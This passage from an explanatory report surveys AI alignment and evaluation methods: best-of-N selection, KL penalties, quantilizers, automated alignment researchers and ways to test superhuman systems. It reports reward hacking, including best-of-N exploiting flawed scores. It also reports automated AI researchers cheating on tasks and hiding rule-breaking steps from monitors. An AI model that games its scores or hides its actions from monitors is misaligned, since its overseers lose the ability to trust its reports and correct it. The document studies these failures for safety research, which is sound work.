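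The more actions an AI searches through, the more likely it is to choose one that exploits a flaw in the score. Suppose one in 10,000 possible actions exploits such a flaw and outscores every action that doesn't. If the AI draws 100 actions at random and takes the one with the highest score, it has about a 1% chance of choosing an exploit. With 10,000 draws the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly 100%. Engineers call this method best-of-N, where N is the number of draws, and often use it to choose among a language model's answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the model doing the scoring may be accurate only on typical answers, and that a larger N makes the winning answer less typical. It proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers.

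### Imitating people

A more direct way to avoid extreme actions is to train the AI to do what people would do. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, compares training an AI to write the code a particular person would write with training it to write whatever code achieves a goal. Imitation leaves much less room for unexpected methods. A perfect imitator would cause disasters as often as the people it copied, but would be no better at the job.

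Developers who want more than that usually begin with a model that imitates human text, then train it to earn a reward while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / D(a))

where P(a) is the trained system's probability of taking action a and D(a) is the imitation's.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The penalty keeps the system close to the imitation, which only predicts what people would do. In a new situation, a sensible predictor can't rule out actions that people would never take. Suppose it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000. If the reward is large enough, the trained system will take that action every time and incur a single penalty of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, however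 harmful the action is.

The researchers prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator. Once something simple but unprecedented has happened, an AI can earn nearly the maximum reward at a small KL penalty, even if the people the imitator learned from were perfectly safe. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly because simple new events keep occurring, as developers of driverless cars have found with road conditions. When the researchers trained a language model, Mixtral, it exploited the imitation's uncertainty in the way the theory predicts, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. As a solution, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. The ideal version would take too much computation to run, so nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

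Even if the imitation were perfect, the penalty would still limit only the average divergence, so a system could make one rare action much more common with little increase in the penalty. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000 adds only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. If a flaw in the score gives that action a million points, the average score rises by about 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when a score has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but more likely than under an exponential distribution, a system can earn a very high score and achieve nothing useful while its divergence is practically zero. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty can work.

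### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper as a compromise between copying people and maximising a score. In MIRI's summary of the paper, the quantilizer starts from a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

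Its advantage is a limit on harm that doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and h(a) the harm the action does, which can't be negative. Then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q, for every action a

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The first line holds because the top fraction has a total base probability of q, so choosing only from it multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q. Actions below the cut-off get probability zero. The second line follows from multiplying each probability by the action's harm and summing, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base.

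If one in 100,000 human-like actions is disastrous and q = 0.01, the risk is at most one in 1,000 per action. At that maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent actions is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. For people taking the same number of actions, it is about 1%.

The table shows what the extra risk buys if the scores of human actions follow a normal distribution.

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the human average | Highest risk per action | Highest risk over 1,000 actions |
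|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the maximum risk per action by ten but raises the score by less than the previous cut did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that someone lowering q would see performance improve as the risk rose, until a failure that could be sudden. The risks in the table are worst cases, which occur only if the score ranks all the disastrous actions near the top. If disasters are equally common at every rank, the risk stays at one in 100,000 whatever q is.

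This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence, which doesn't cap the probability of any single action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6, from its base. Another system with the same divergence could take the disastrous actions about 46% of the time, while the quantilizer takes them at most 0.1% of the time.

Best-of-N has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, since 100 draws can make an action at most 100 times as likely to be chosen. Choosing less greedily from the same draws may still help. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. In one condition, the models completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3% without any selection. Always taking the top-scoring candidate changed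 these figures to 48.7% and 7.8%, while choosing at random with strong weight on high scores changed them to 53.0% and 5.2%. Very weak selection lost most of the improvement. In another condition, with noisy outputs, the weighted random choice gained only about one percentage point over taking the top score.

Adding a safety filter to best-of-N doesn't solve the problem either. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard every candidate that fails a learned safety check and take the best of the rest. As the number of candidates grows, an unsafe one that passes the check becomes more likely to outrank all the safe ones. Limiting how far selection can depart from the base model keeps this risk from growing, but it can't correct errors in the check.

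### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The limit on harm applies to each choice separately, so harm can still build up over several steps. Suppose the insurer's AI scores well by keeping payouts low, and at any stage of a claim one human assessor in 100 would ask for another document. If assessors made each decision independently, only one in 10 billion claims would get five such requests in a row. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make all five every time, because each request is within the top 1% of human actions, and the customer might give up. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole plan would limit the risk to one in 100 million, but it would lose most of the improvement at each step. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

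Carey points out that the proof also assumes that whatever the score leaves out is harmful. But people do good things that a score doesn't count, such as phoning an elderly customer to explain a decision, and these hidden benefits may offset the hidden harms in their behaviour. A quantilizer that ranks the phone calls low will lose the benefits and may keep the harms. When the score can underestimate an action's value as well as overestimate it, the quantilizer's guarantee no longer holds, and plain imitation has a better guarantee.

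The experimental results are also mixed. Carey tested AI systems on three simple simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop along but was rewarded for leaning forward. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than systems that maximised the score. But they did substantially better than plain imitators only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. This is reasonable evidence against maximising a misleading score, but weak evidence that quantilizing is worth the extra effort over imitating people.

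Finding a trustworthy base distribution may be harder still. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 human actions is disastrous, the insurer would need records of about 300,000 actions with no disasters. If it used a language model's imitation of people instead, the limit would apply to the model's probabilities, including any errors in them. For example, if the model gave a probability of one in 1,000 to an action that no person would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action with a probability of one in ten. In a reply to readers of a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, one of a related proposal's authors calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

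A quantilizer might also build a successor that isn't a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no particular reason to pass on its own restraint. MIRI's summary argues that if people would find it bizarre to hand decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so. That is reassuring if the quantilizer is based on the behaviour of claims assessors, but AI researchers routinely build systems that maximise scores, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would too.

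### An automated researcher of about human ability

Another proposal is to deliberately give AI researchers' work to an AI, but limit how capable that AI is. Developers would first build a system they could trust, about as capable as a human researcher, and have it work out how to align more powerful systems.

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then run this researcher on a vast scale to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a deadline of four years. On AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, but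 research on the idea continued elsewhere. Leike moved to Anthropic and contributed to one of the main results so far.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. On their scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, when the researchers tried one of the copies' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The copies also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, for example, they could score well without using the weak teacher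 by choosing the most common answer, which was often correct.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Teams of five AI researchers proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. These methods also worked on tests the AI researchers had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The AI researchers overtook the best human ideas after an average of six hours. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

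The comparison favoured the AI researchers, because they could improve their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result mainly as evidence for dividing up the work. Their monitors caught cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In some of these, the AI researchers hid a step that broke the rules, and the monitors may have missed other cases.

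These systems don't yet match the researcher in OpenAI's plan. They outperform people on research that a program can score, but they need close monitoring to keep them honest. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, which claims success only on "well-characterized" failures. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects experiments to be the easiest part to automate. Deciding what alignment means and how to measure it is harder, because there is no reliable signal of progress. A subtle error would also be most dangerous in this work, since people might not notice it.

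### The case for starting with trustworthy, human-like AI

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is an optimistic reply to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The essay proposes first building AIs that resemble the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then having them solve the rest of the problem. It imagines 10,000 of these AIs working as researchers at ten times human speed, which would produce 100,000 person-years of work in a year.

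The argument depends on whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations where the AI has much more power. The essay describes this as plausible, because models that learn to follow instructions in one area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in others, such as programming. After that, each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, and its ability to check the successor's work would grow at about the same rate as the difficulty.

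In a more cautious version, developers would start with a system that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take people a year. They would ask it to build one that can be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on, so no one would have to trust the first AI with great power. The first system could test its successor on past problems, such as forecasting questions, for which it had the answers and the successor did not.

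The book's authors think the plan is circular. In a passage that the essay quotes, they argue that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve alignment, while one that could would be too intelligent to trust before somebody had solved it. The book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, adds that a system which behaves well 95% of the time may still end in catastrophe. It also argues that AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first ones powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

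The essay replies that the task needs many competent researchers rather than one superhuman genius, and that an AI trained on year-long research tasks has no obvious reason to go against its instructions on similar ones. One commenter objects that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. The automated researchers' record supports both sides. They did useful work, and most runs showed no cheating, but a program could check the results in these experiments, and the plan eventually needs research for which no such program exists.

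### Many fast copies

A group of AI copies may be far more capable than a person even if each copy is not. Twenty thousand human-level copies running at ten times human speed would do 200,000 person-years of work in a year. *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to improve on roughly that amount of work. A company could therefore cap each system at human level and still create something close to a superintelligence. Combining AI labour in this way has begun on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

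Running many fast copies of an AI also multiplies accidents. If a person makes ten important decisions a day and one in 100,000 is disastrous, they will cause a disaster about once in 40 years of work. At the same rate per decision, 10,000 copies working ten times as fast would make a million decisions and cause about ten disasters a day. Because the copies share the same faults, many might also make the same mistake at once.

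The essay asks why 1,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. That is a fair reply to the fear that numbers alone create bad motives, but it doesn't address accidents or a shared flaw that nobody has noticed. It is also unclear how much the copies would achieve, because some research has to happen in sequence. Copies running at ten times human speed could complete at most ten years of successive steps in a year, however many there are. For safety, the practical answer is to limit the whole group, so a target of "no more capable than a human researcher" should also set how many copies may run, how fast, and how many actions they may take before a person reviews them.

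### Deceit and error in human behaviour

People lie, cut corners and make mistakes, so an AI that stays within the human range may do the same. If one in 1,000 of the assessors' actions is dishonest and dishonesty raises the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be dishonest up to 10% of the time. How people behave under supervision is also poor evidence of what they would do with great power. The essay admits that most people, even ethical ones, would not leave democracy intact if they ruled the world.

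Developers can respond by copying only the best people, or by removing known misconduct from the training examples. If the insurer removed 90% of the dishonest actions, the maximum would fall from 10% to about 1%. But it can remove only the dishonesty it has detected, so what remains will tend to be the hardest to detect.

The human standard may not be very demanding. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considered whether to trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a median human would reach. Hubinger thought it was close and leaned towards Claude, but remained very worried about future systems. Being as well-meaning as an ordinary person is evidently not enough to make a much more powerful system safe.

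### Competition from systems without a cap

Karnofsky guesses that in a competitive world, AI that pursues goals freely will eventually get more done than AI that imitates people. A company that limits its systems may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and its caution would then protect nobody. The table of quantilizer scores shows the same pressure on a small scale, since a rival can always get a better score by choosing a lower q.

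Karnofsky replies that limited systems might not have to win for long. They could do a great deal of safety research, demonstrate the dangers to sceptics, and fix security holes before more dangerous systems exploit them. If the leading company were six months ahead and its automated researchers worked at ten times human speed, they could complete up to five years' worth of successive research steps in that time.

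But it might spend those years on something else. Cotton-Barratt notes that automating alignment experiments takes largely the same skills as automating research on making AI more capable. Whether the limited systems help therefore depends on what their owners ask them to do, and Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to predict how cautious the world will be. Companies would find it easier to keep a cap if their rivals had to keep it too. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Some campaigners go further and call for a ban on superintelligence.

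## Judging an AI that outperforms every human expert

A company that refuses to cap its systems may end up with one that beats every human expert. Testers may then lack people good enough to supply a human baseline, people who can tell whether an answer is right, or both. In chess, for example, no grandmaster can match a top program, but any beginner can see who won the game. Some of METR's tasks already lack a measured baseline, as ErnestScribbler notes, because no hired expert succeeded at them.

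Testers can still check an answer directly if checking is easy enough, or act on it and measure the result. If they can do neither, they can look for contradictions between answers or rely on a judge who is less capable than the system. These methods are listed roughly from strongest evidence to weakest, and for some kinds of work only the weakest evidence is available.

### Answers that are easy to check

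Some answers take far less skill to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand could take 24 trial divisions, one for each prime number up to 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, which even someone who couldn't find the factors can do.

Mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean have the same property. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. *From AGI to ASI* lists several AI results of 2026, including a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. It also lists the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver must set n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that, for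 some fixed number δ above zero, every method that always works needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI's AI found a method that needs fewer steps than that for every δ, once n is large enough. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof.

The check shows that one precisely worded statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand its reasoning, so it is stronger evidence than the opinion of a human referee, who might miss a mistake.

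Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. If the definition of a "step" counted any call to another program as one step, a method could pass the whole puzzle to another program and finish in a single step, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Someone therefore has to read the definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. They also have to check that the proof uses only standard axioms, because Lean lets an author assume anything, including the conclusion.

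The check also doesn't show that the method is useful. For example, a method with a running time of 2^(100n/log₂ n) would refute the hypothesis, but it would be slower than trying every possible answer, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, unless n is more than 2^100, or about 10^30.

A checked proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds, which is the most serious gap for someone judging a superhuman target. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that OpenAI's models produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in Lean. If a laboratory tried 5,000 open problems and published the 300 it solved, every proof could be correct even though the system had failed 94% of the time. A tester could fix the list of problems in advance, but people would then score zero, because nobody has solved an open problem, and an AI that solved one in a hundred would beat them. A fairer test gives new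 problems to the AI and to mathematicians at the same time.

### Measured outcomes and contests

When nobody can check an answer by inspecting it, testers can sometimes try it out. For example, they can time a program without understanding why it is fast. One task in METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* was to make a piece of code run as fast as possible, and two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found solutions that beat those of all nine human experts. This doesn't show that the models beat the best people, because nine experts chosen at random would have only about a 9% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of their profession. METR also cautioned that its tasks were smaller than real research, with clearer objectives and faster feedback.

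The same kind of measurement can compare AI systems with each other once humans no longer serve as the comparison. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

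Games allow a direct contest. Chess players' Elo ratings predict the score of the stronger side as

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings, a win counts as one and a draw as half. If one program scores 91% against the best human player, it is about 400 points ahead. If a second program scores 91% against the first, it is about 800 points ahead of the human and should score 99% in a match that no longer needs to take place. The scale can therefore continue far above the human level.

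Rating a player means assuming that strength against one opponent carries over to the next. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that simple strategies designed to exploit Go programs have beaten them. A program that is superhuman on average can therefore still fail badly in the worst case. The result of a game also doesn't show which moves were mistakes.

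Outside games, the outcome may come late or never. As Fluri and colleagues note, nobody can test a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is then jailed. The insurer would have the same problem with software that detected fraud better than any investigator. If it refused every claim the software flagged, it might never learn which refusals were wrong. It could instead choose 100 flagged claims at random and pay for a full investigation of each, with bank records and site visits. If 90 proved fraudulent, the insurer could estimate that about 90% of all flagged claims were fraudulent, give or take six percentage points. This is expensive, and it works only for fraud that a thorough investigation can uncover.

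### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a forecasting system gives a 70% chance that interest rates will rise this year and a 50% chance that they won't. These sum to 1.2, but the true probabilities must sum to 1, so at least one forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more, even if nobody knows which. Lowering both by 0.1 would improve the system's average Brier score whatever happened, from 0.17 to 0.16 if rates rose and from 0.37 to 0.36 if they didn't.

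Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. A consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where the x's are questions and f(x) is the system's answer to x. P is a relationship between the questions that a person can verify, and Q is a relationship that the right answers must then have. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high as its chance of winning. One violation proves that the system is wrong somewhere.

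The researchers tested the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its rating. Rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, and swapping the two sides' pieces makes no difference to the player whose turn it is. The rating should also stay about the same after a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends.

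| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

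The last column shows errors of more than half the distance between a draw and a win, and there were about 180 of these among the rotated boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. Once Black had played it, the estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

Such errors are rare, but their measured rate depends on how hard testers look for them. An algorithm that deliberately searched for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Giving Leela eight times as much search made the errors only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. A superhuman system can therefore fail a human-calibrated reliability target if its rare blunders are worse than an expert's.

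The same study tested language models on questions without known answers. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes became more willing to grant bail when a suspect had committed more crimes. Both models are long out of date, but the tests are easy to repeat on new ones.

Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster that gave every event a 50% chance would pass the test that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening sum to 1. A developer could also train a system to pass familiar checks without making it more accurate. The tests are more useful for comparing AI with people. The insurer could give its assessors and its software the same claims twice, changing only irrelevant details, and count how often each reversed its decision. This would give a human baseline for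 inconsistency, even on claims where nobody knows the right answer.

### Weaker judges

Often the only available judge is less capable than the system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) simulated this problem with two AI models. A weak model labelled a set of questions, making many mistakes, and a strong model learned from those labels. The researchers then calculated the share of the performance gap that the strong model had recovered:

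(strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If a weak model gets 60% right and a strong model gets 90% right after training on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half of that gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when trained on answers from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. A method that let GPT-4 favor its own confident answers over the weak model's raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

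A student model can surpass its teacher because it has already learned a good deal about the subject and may need the labels only to identify the task. This works best when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the insurer's trainees decide 70% of complicated claims correctly. If their errors follow no pattern, software trained on their decisions may learn the underlying rules and outperform them. But if all the errors come from refusing valid subsidence claims, the software will learn to refuse those claims too. It would then look almost perfect when tested against the trainees' own decisions.

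*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives this a theoretical basis. It finds that the student is limited mainly by the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and by training that goes on so long that the student copies the teacher's mistakes. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error were 0.30 and the disagreement 0.12, the student's error would be at most 0.18. This would help testers, who can measure disagreement without knowing any right answers. But without those answers, it is hard to tell whether the assumptions hold for a particular pair of models.

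Wen and colleagues' automated researchers reached 97% on small models, the highest score in this line of work. The team could calculate that figure only because they had the correct answers and had hidden them from the student. If a system surpassed every expert, nobody would have the answers needed to measure how much of its ability weak supervision had recovered. Researchers can use these experiments to identify promising training methods, but not to certify a superhuman system.

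### A score that needs no people

The Legg-Hutter score would do away with human judges and human baselines altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and it underlies the loose thresholds for AGI and ASI in *From AGI to ASI*. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, and V is the agent's expected total reward on the task, from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the task, and the sum covers every task a computer could simulate. A task with a 10-bit program has a weight of one in 1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion. The formula contains no human results, so it works the same way above the human level as below it.

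Nobody can compute the score, because there is no general way to find K. A 30-bit program that simulates a task proves that K is at most 30. To prove that K is exactly 30, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the score "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get ever closer to it, but there is no way to tell how close it is. They estimated the score by testing agents on a random sample of programs.

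Even an exact score might not measure what people care about. The weights depend on the programming language. If a task's shortest program is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller in the first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments. But it rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for giving simple tasks more weight, which is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The insurer would also have reason to object, because simulating a storm-damage claim takes a far longer program than simulating noughts and crosses. An AI that outperformed every assessor in the world would barely raise its score by doing so.

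### Work that depends on judgement

Human judges are still needed for work that has no quick test. METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America does not report the size of that gap or a human score for designing evaluations.

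METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR. Either way, models have improved at the task from a low starting point.

The philosophical task probably uses the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026). Human experts rated each critique overall and on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central the point it criticized was to the text. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes one way of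 scoring a model on the dataset. The model rates the same critiques, and its penalty depends on how far its ratings are from those of a reference human rater. Half of the penalty comes from the overall rating.

Scoring a model by its distance from a human rater can still reveal superhuman performance if people's errors are random. Suppose each expert's rating differs from a critique's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two experts will then differ by about 0.17 on average, while a perfect judge will differ from either of them by only 0.12. A model could therefore show better judgement than the experts by agreeing with one expert more closely than another expert does. If the experts share a mistaken view, however, a model that is right will get a worse score for disagreeing with them.

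People can usually recognise work that is clearly worse than their own, so METR's finding that models are worse than its staff at designing evaluations is fairly trustworthy. If METR later found that models had overtaken its staff, that result would be harder to interpret, because staff might reject an excellent design that they didn't understand or approve a poor one that looked impressive.

Other tests by METR show the same contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR thought the later Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain about this.

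A superhuman target is therefore testable in some fields and hard to test in others. AI is also most likely to meet the target in the fields that are easiest to test, because developers can use automatic checks for training as well as for testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. A laboratory that wants "superhuman research" should set separate targets for proofs, for experiments and for choosing what to study. It could test the choice of what to study by recording what its AI and its best scientists choose now and comparing the results in two years, although it would probably have replaced the model by then.

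## Whether to aim above people, level with them or elsewhere

Whether anyone should build a superhuman system is a separate question from how to test one. Some researchers want AI to exceed people wherever that would be useful. Campaigners and some politicians want to prohibit, at least for now, AI that exceeds people at nearly everything. Microsoft plans superhuman systems for particular fields, with limits on what they may do. Other researchers think people are the wrong thing to measure AI against.

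### Specialising to exceed people

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human ability is too narrow to be a sensible goal. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and making sense of what they see. Survival did not require chess, so it is hard for people, though fairly easy for computers. We call Magnus Carlsen great because we compare him with other people, but writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Aiming to match people would set a low bar in fields like this and leave out useful tasks that nobody can do.

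Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building specialized AI systems. A system with limited computing power has to divide it among all its tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another. AlphaFold made major progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. The researchers would not expect the best system for that task to also be the best at an unrelated one, such as folding laundry.

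Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. A universally intelligent system would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. A generally intelligent one only has to be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis and Musk think the human brain can do this. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

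The fraction is tiny, but this matters less than it seems to. A claim form with 100 yes-or-no questions could be filled in about 10^30 ways. Most of the possible rules for deciding which claims to pay follow no pattern, so learning one of them would mean memorising about 10^30 answers. No computer could do that either, and no insurer would want to use such a rule. The case for exceeding people therefore has to rest on particular tasks where better performance would be valuable, such as predicting protein shapes or detecting fraud.

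The case for specialists is also weaker than it was for AlphaFold, because the leading language models are each strong at programming, mathematics and security research. The paper partly anticipates this objection by pointing out that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the model. But if that makes a broad system a specialist, developers can no longer use the argument to decide whether to build one broad system or many narrow ones.

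### Behaving better than people

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that powerful machines should be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", because human conduct is a low standard. People do terrible things to each other and easily ignore the suffering of strangers, and a very capable machine with ordinary human ethics would amplify those faults.

The insurer could face a small version of this problem. Suppose its assessors wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims from one district and 6% of otherwise identical claims from another, because they distrust people from the first district. Software could meet a human-level target and still keep the two-point gap, but a target of superhuman conduct would require it to eliminate the gap. The insurer could test for the gap by changing only the address on past claims and checking whether the software's decisions change.

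Price and Vold raise two objections to their own proposal. The first, which they call the "getting started" problem, is that developers would have to tell the machines what to aim for, although people are confused about their ideals and different communities disagree. It is easy to specify that two districts should be treated equally, but not whether a health service should spend its money on a few very sick patients or on many mildly ill ones. The second is that if a machine reached a better moral conclusion than ours, we might be unable to distinguish it from a malfunction.

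The "destination" problem is that people guided by their moral superiors might lose their autonomy and live in what Price and Vold call "a well-curated moral zoo". Even an AI that only allocated hospital resources would take some discretion away from senior doctors. This problem seems easier to avoid, because a system can follow strict standards in its own work without the power to impose them on others. The insurer's software could treat both districts equally and still leave the final decision to a manager. Price and Vold's view that general intelligence has to come with moral authority holds only if people hand over their decisions along with the work.

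### Prohibiting superintelligence for now

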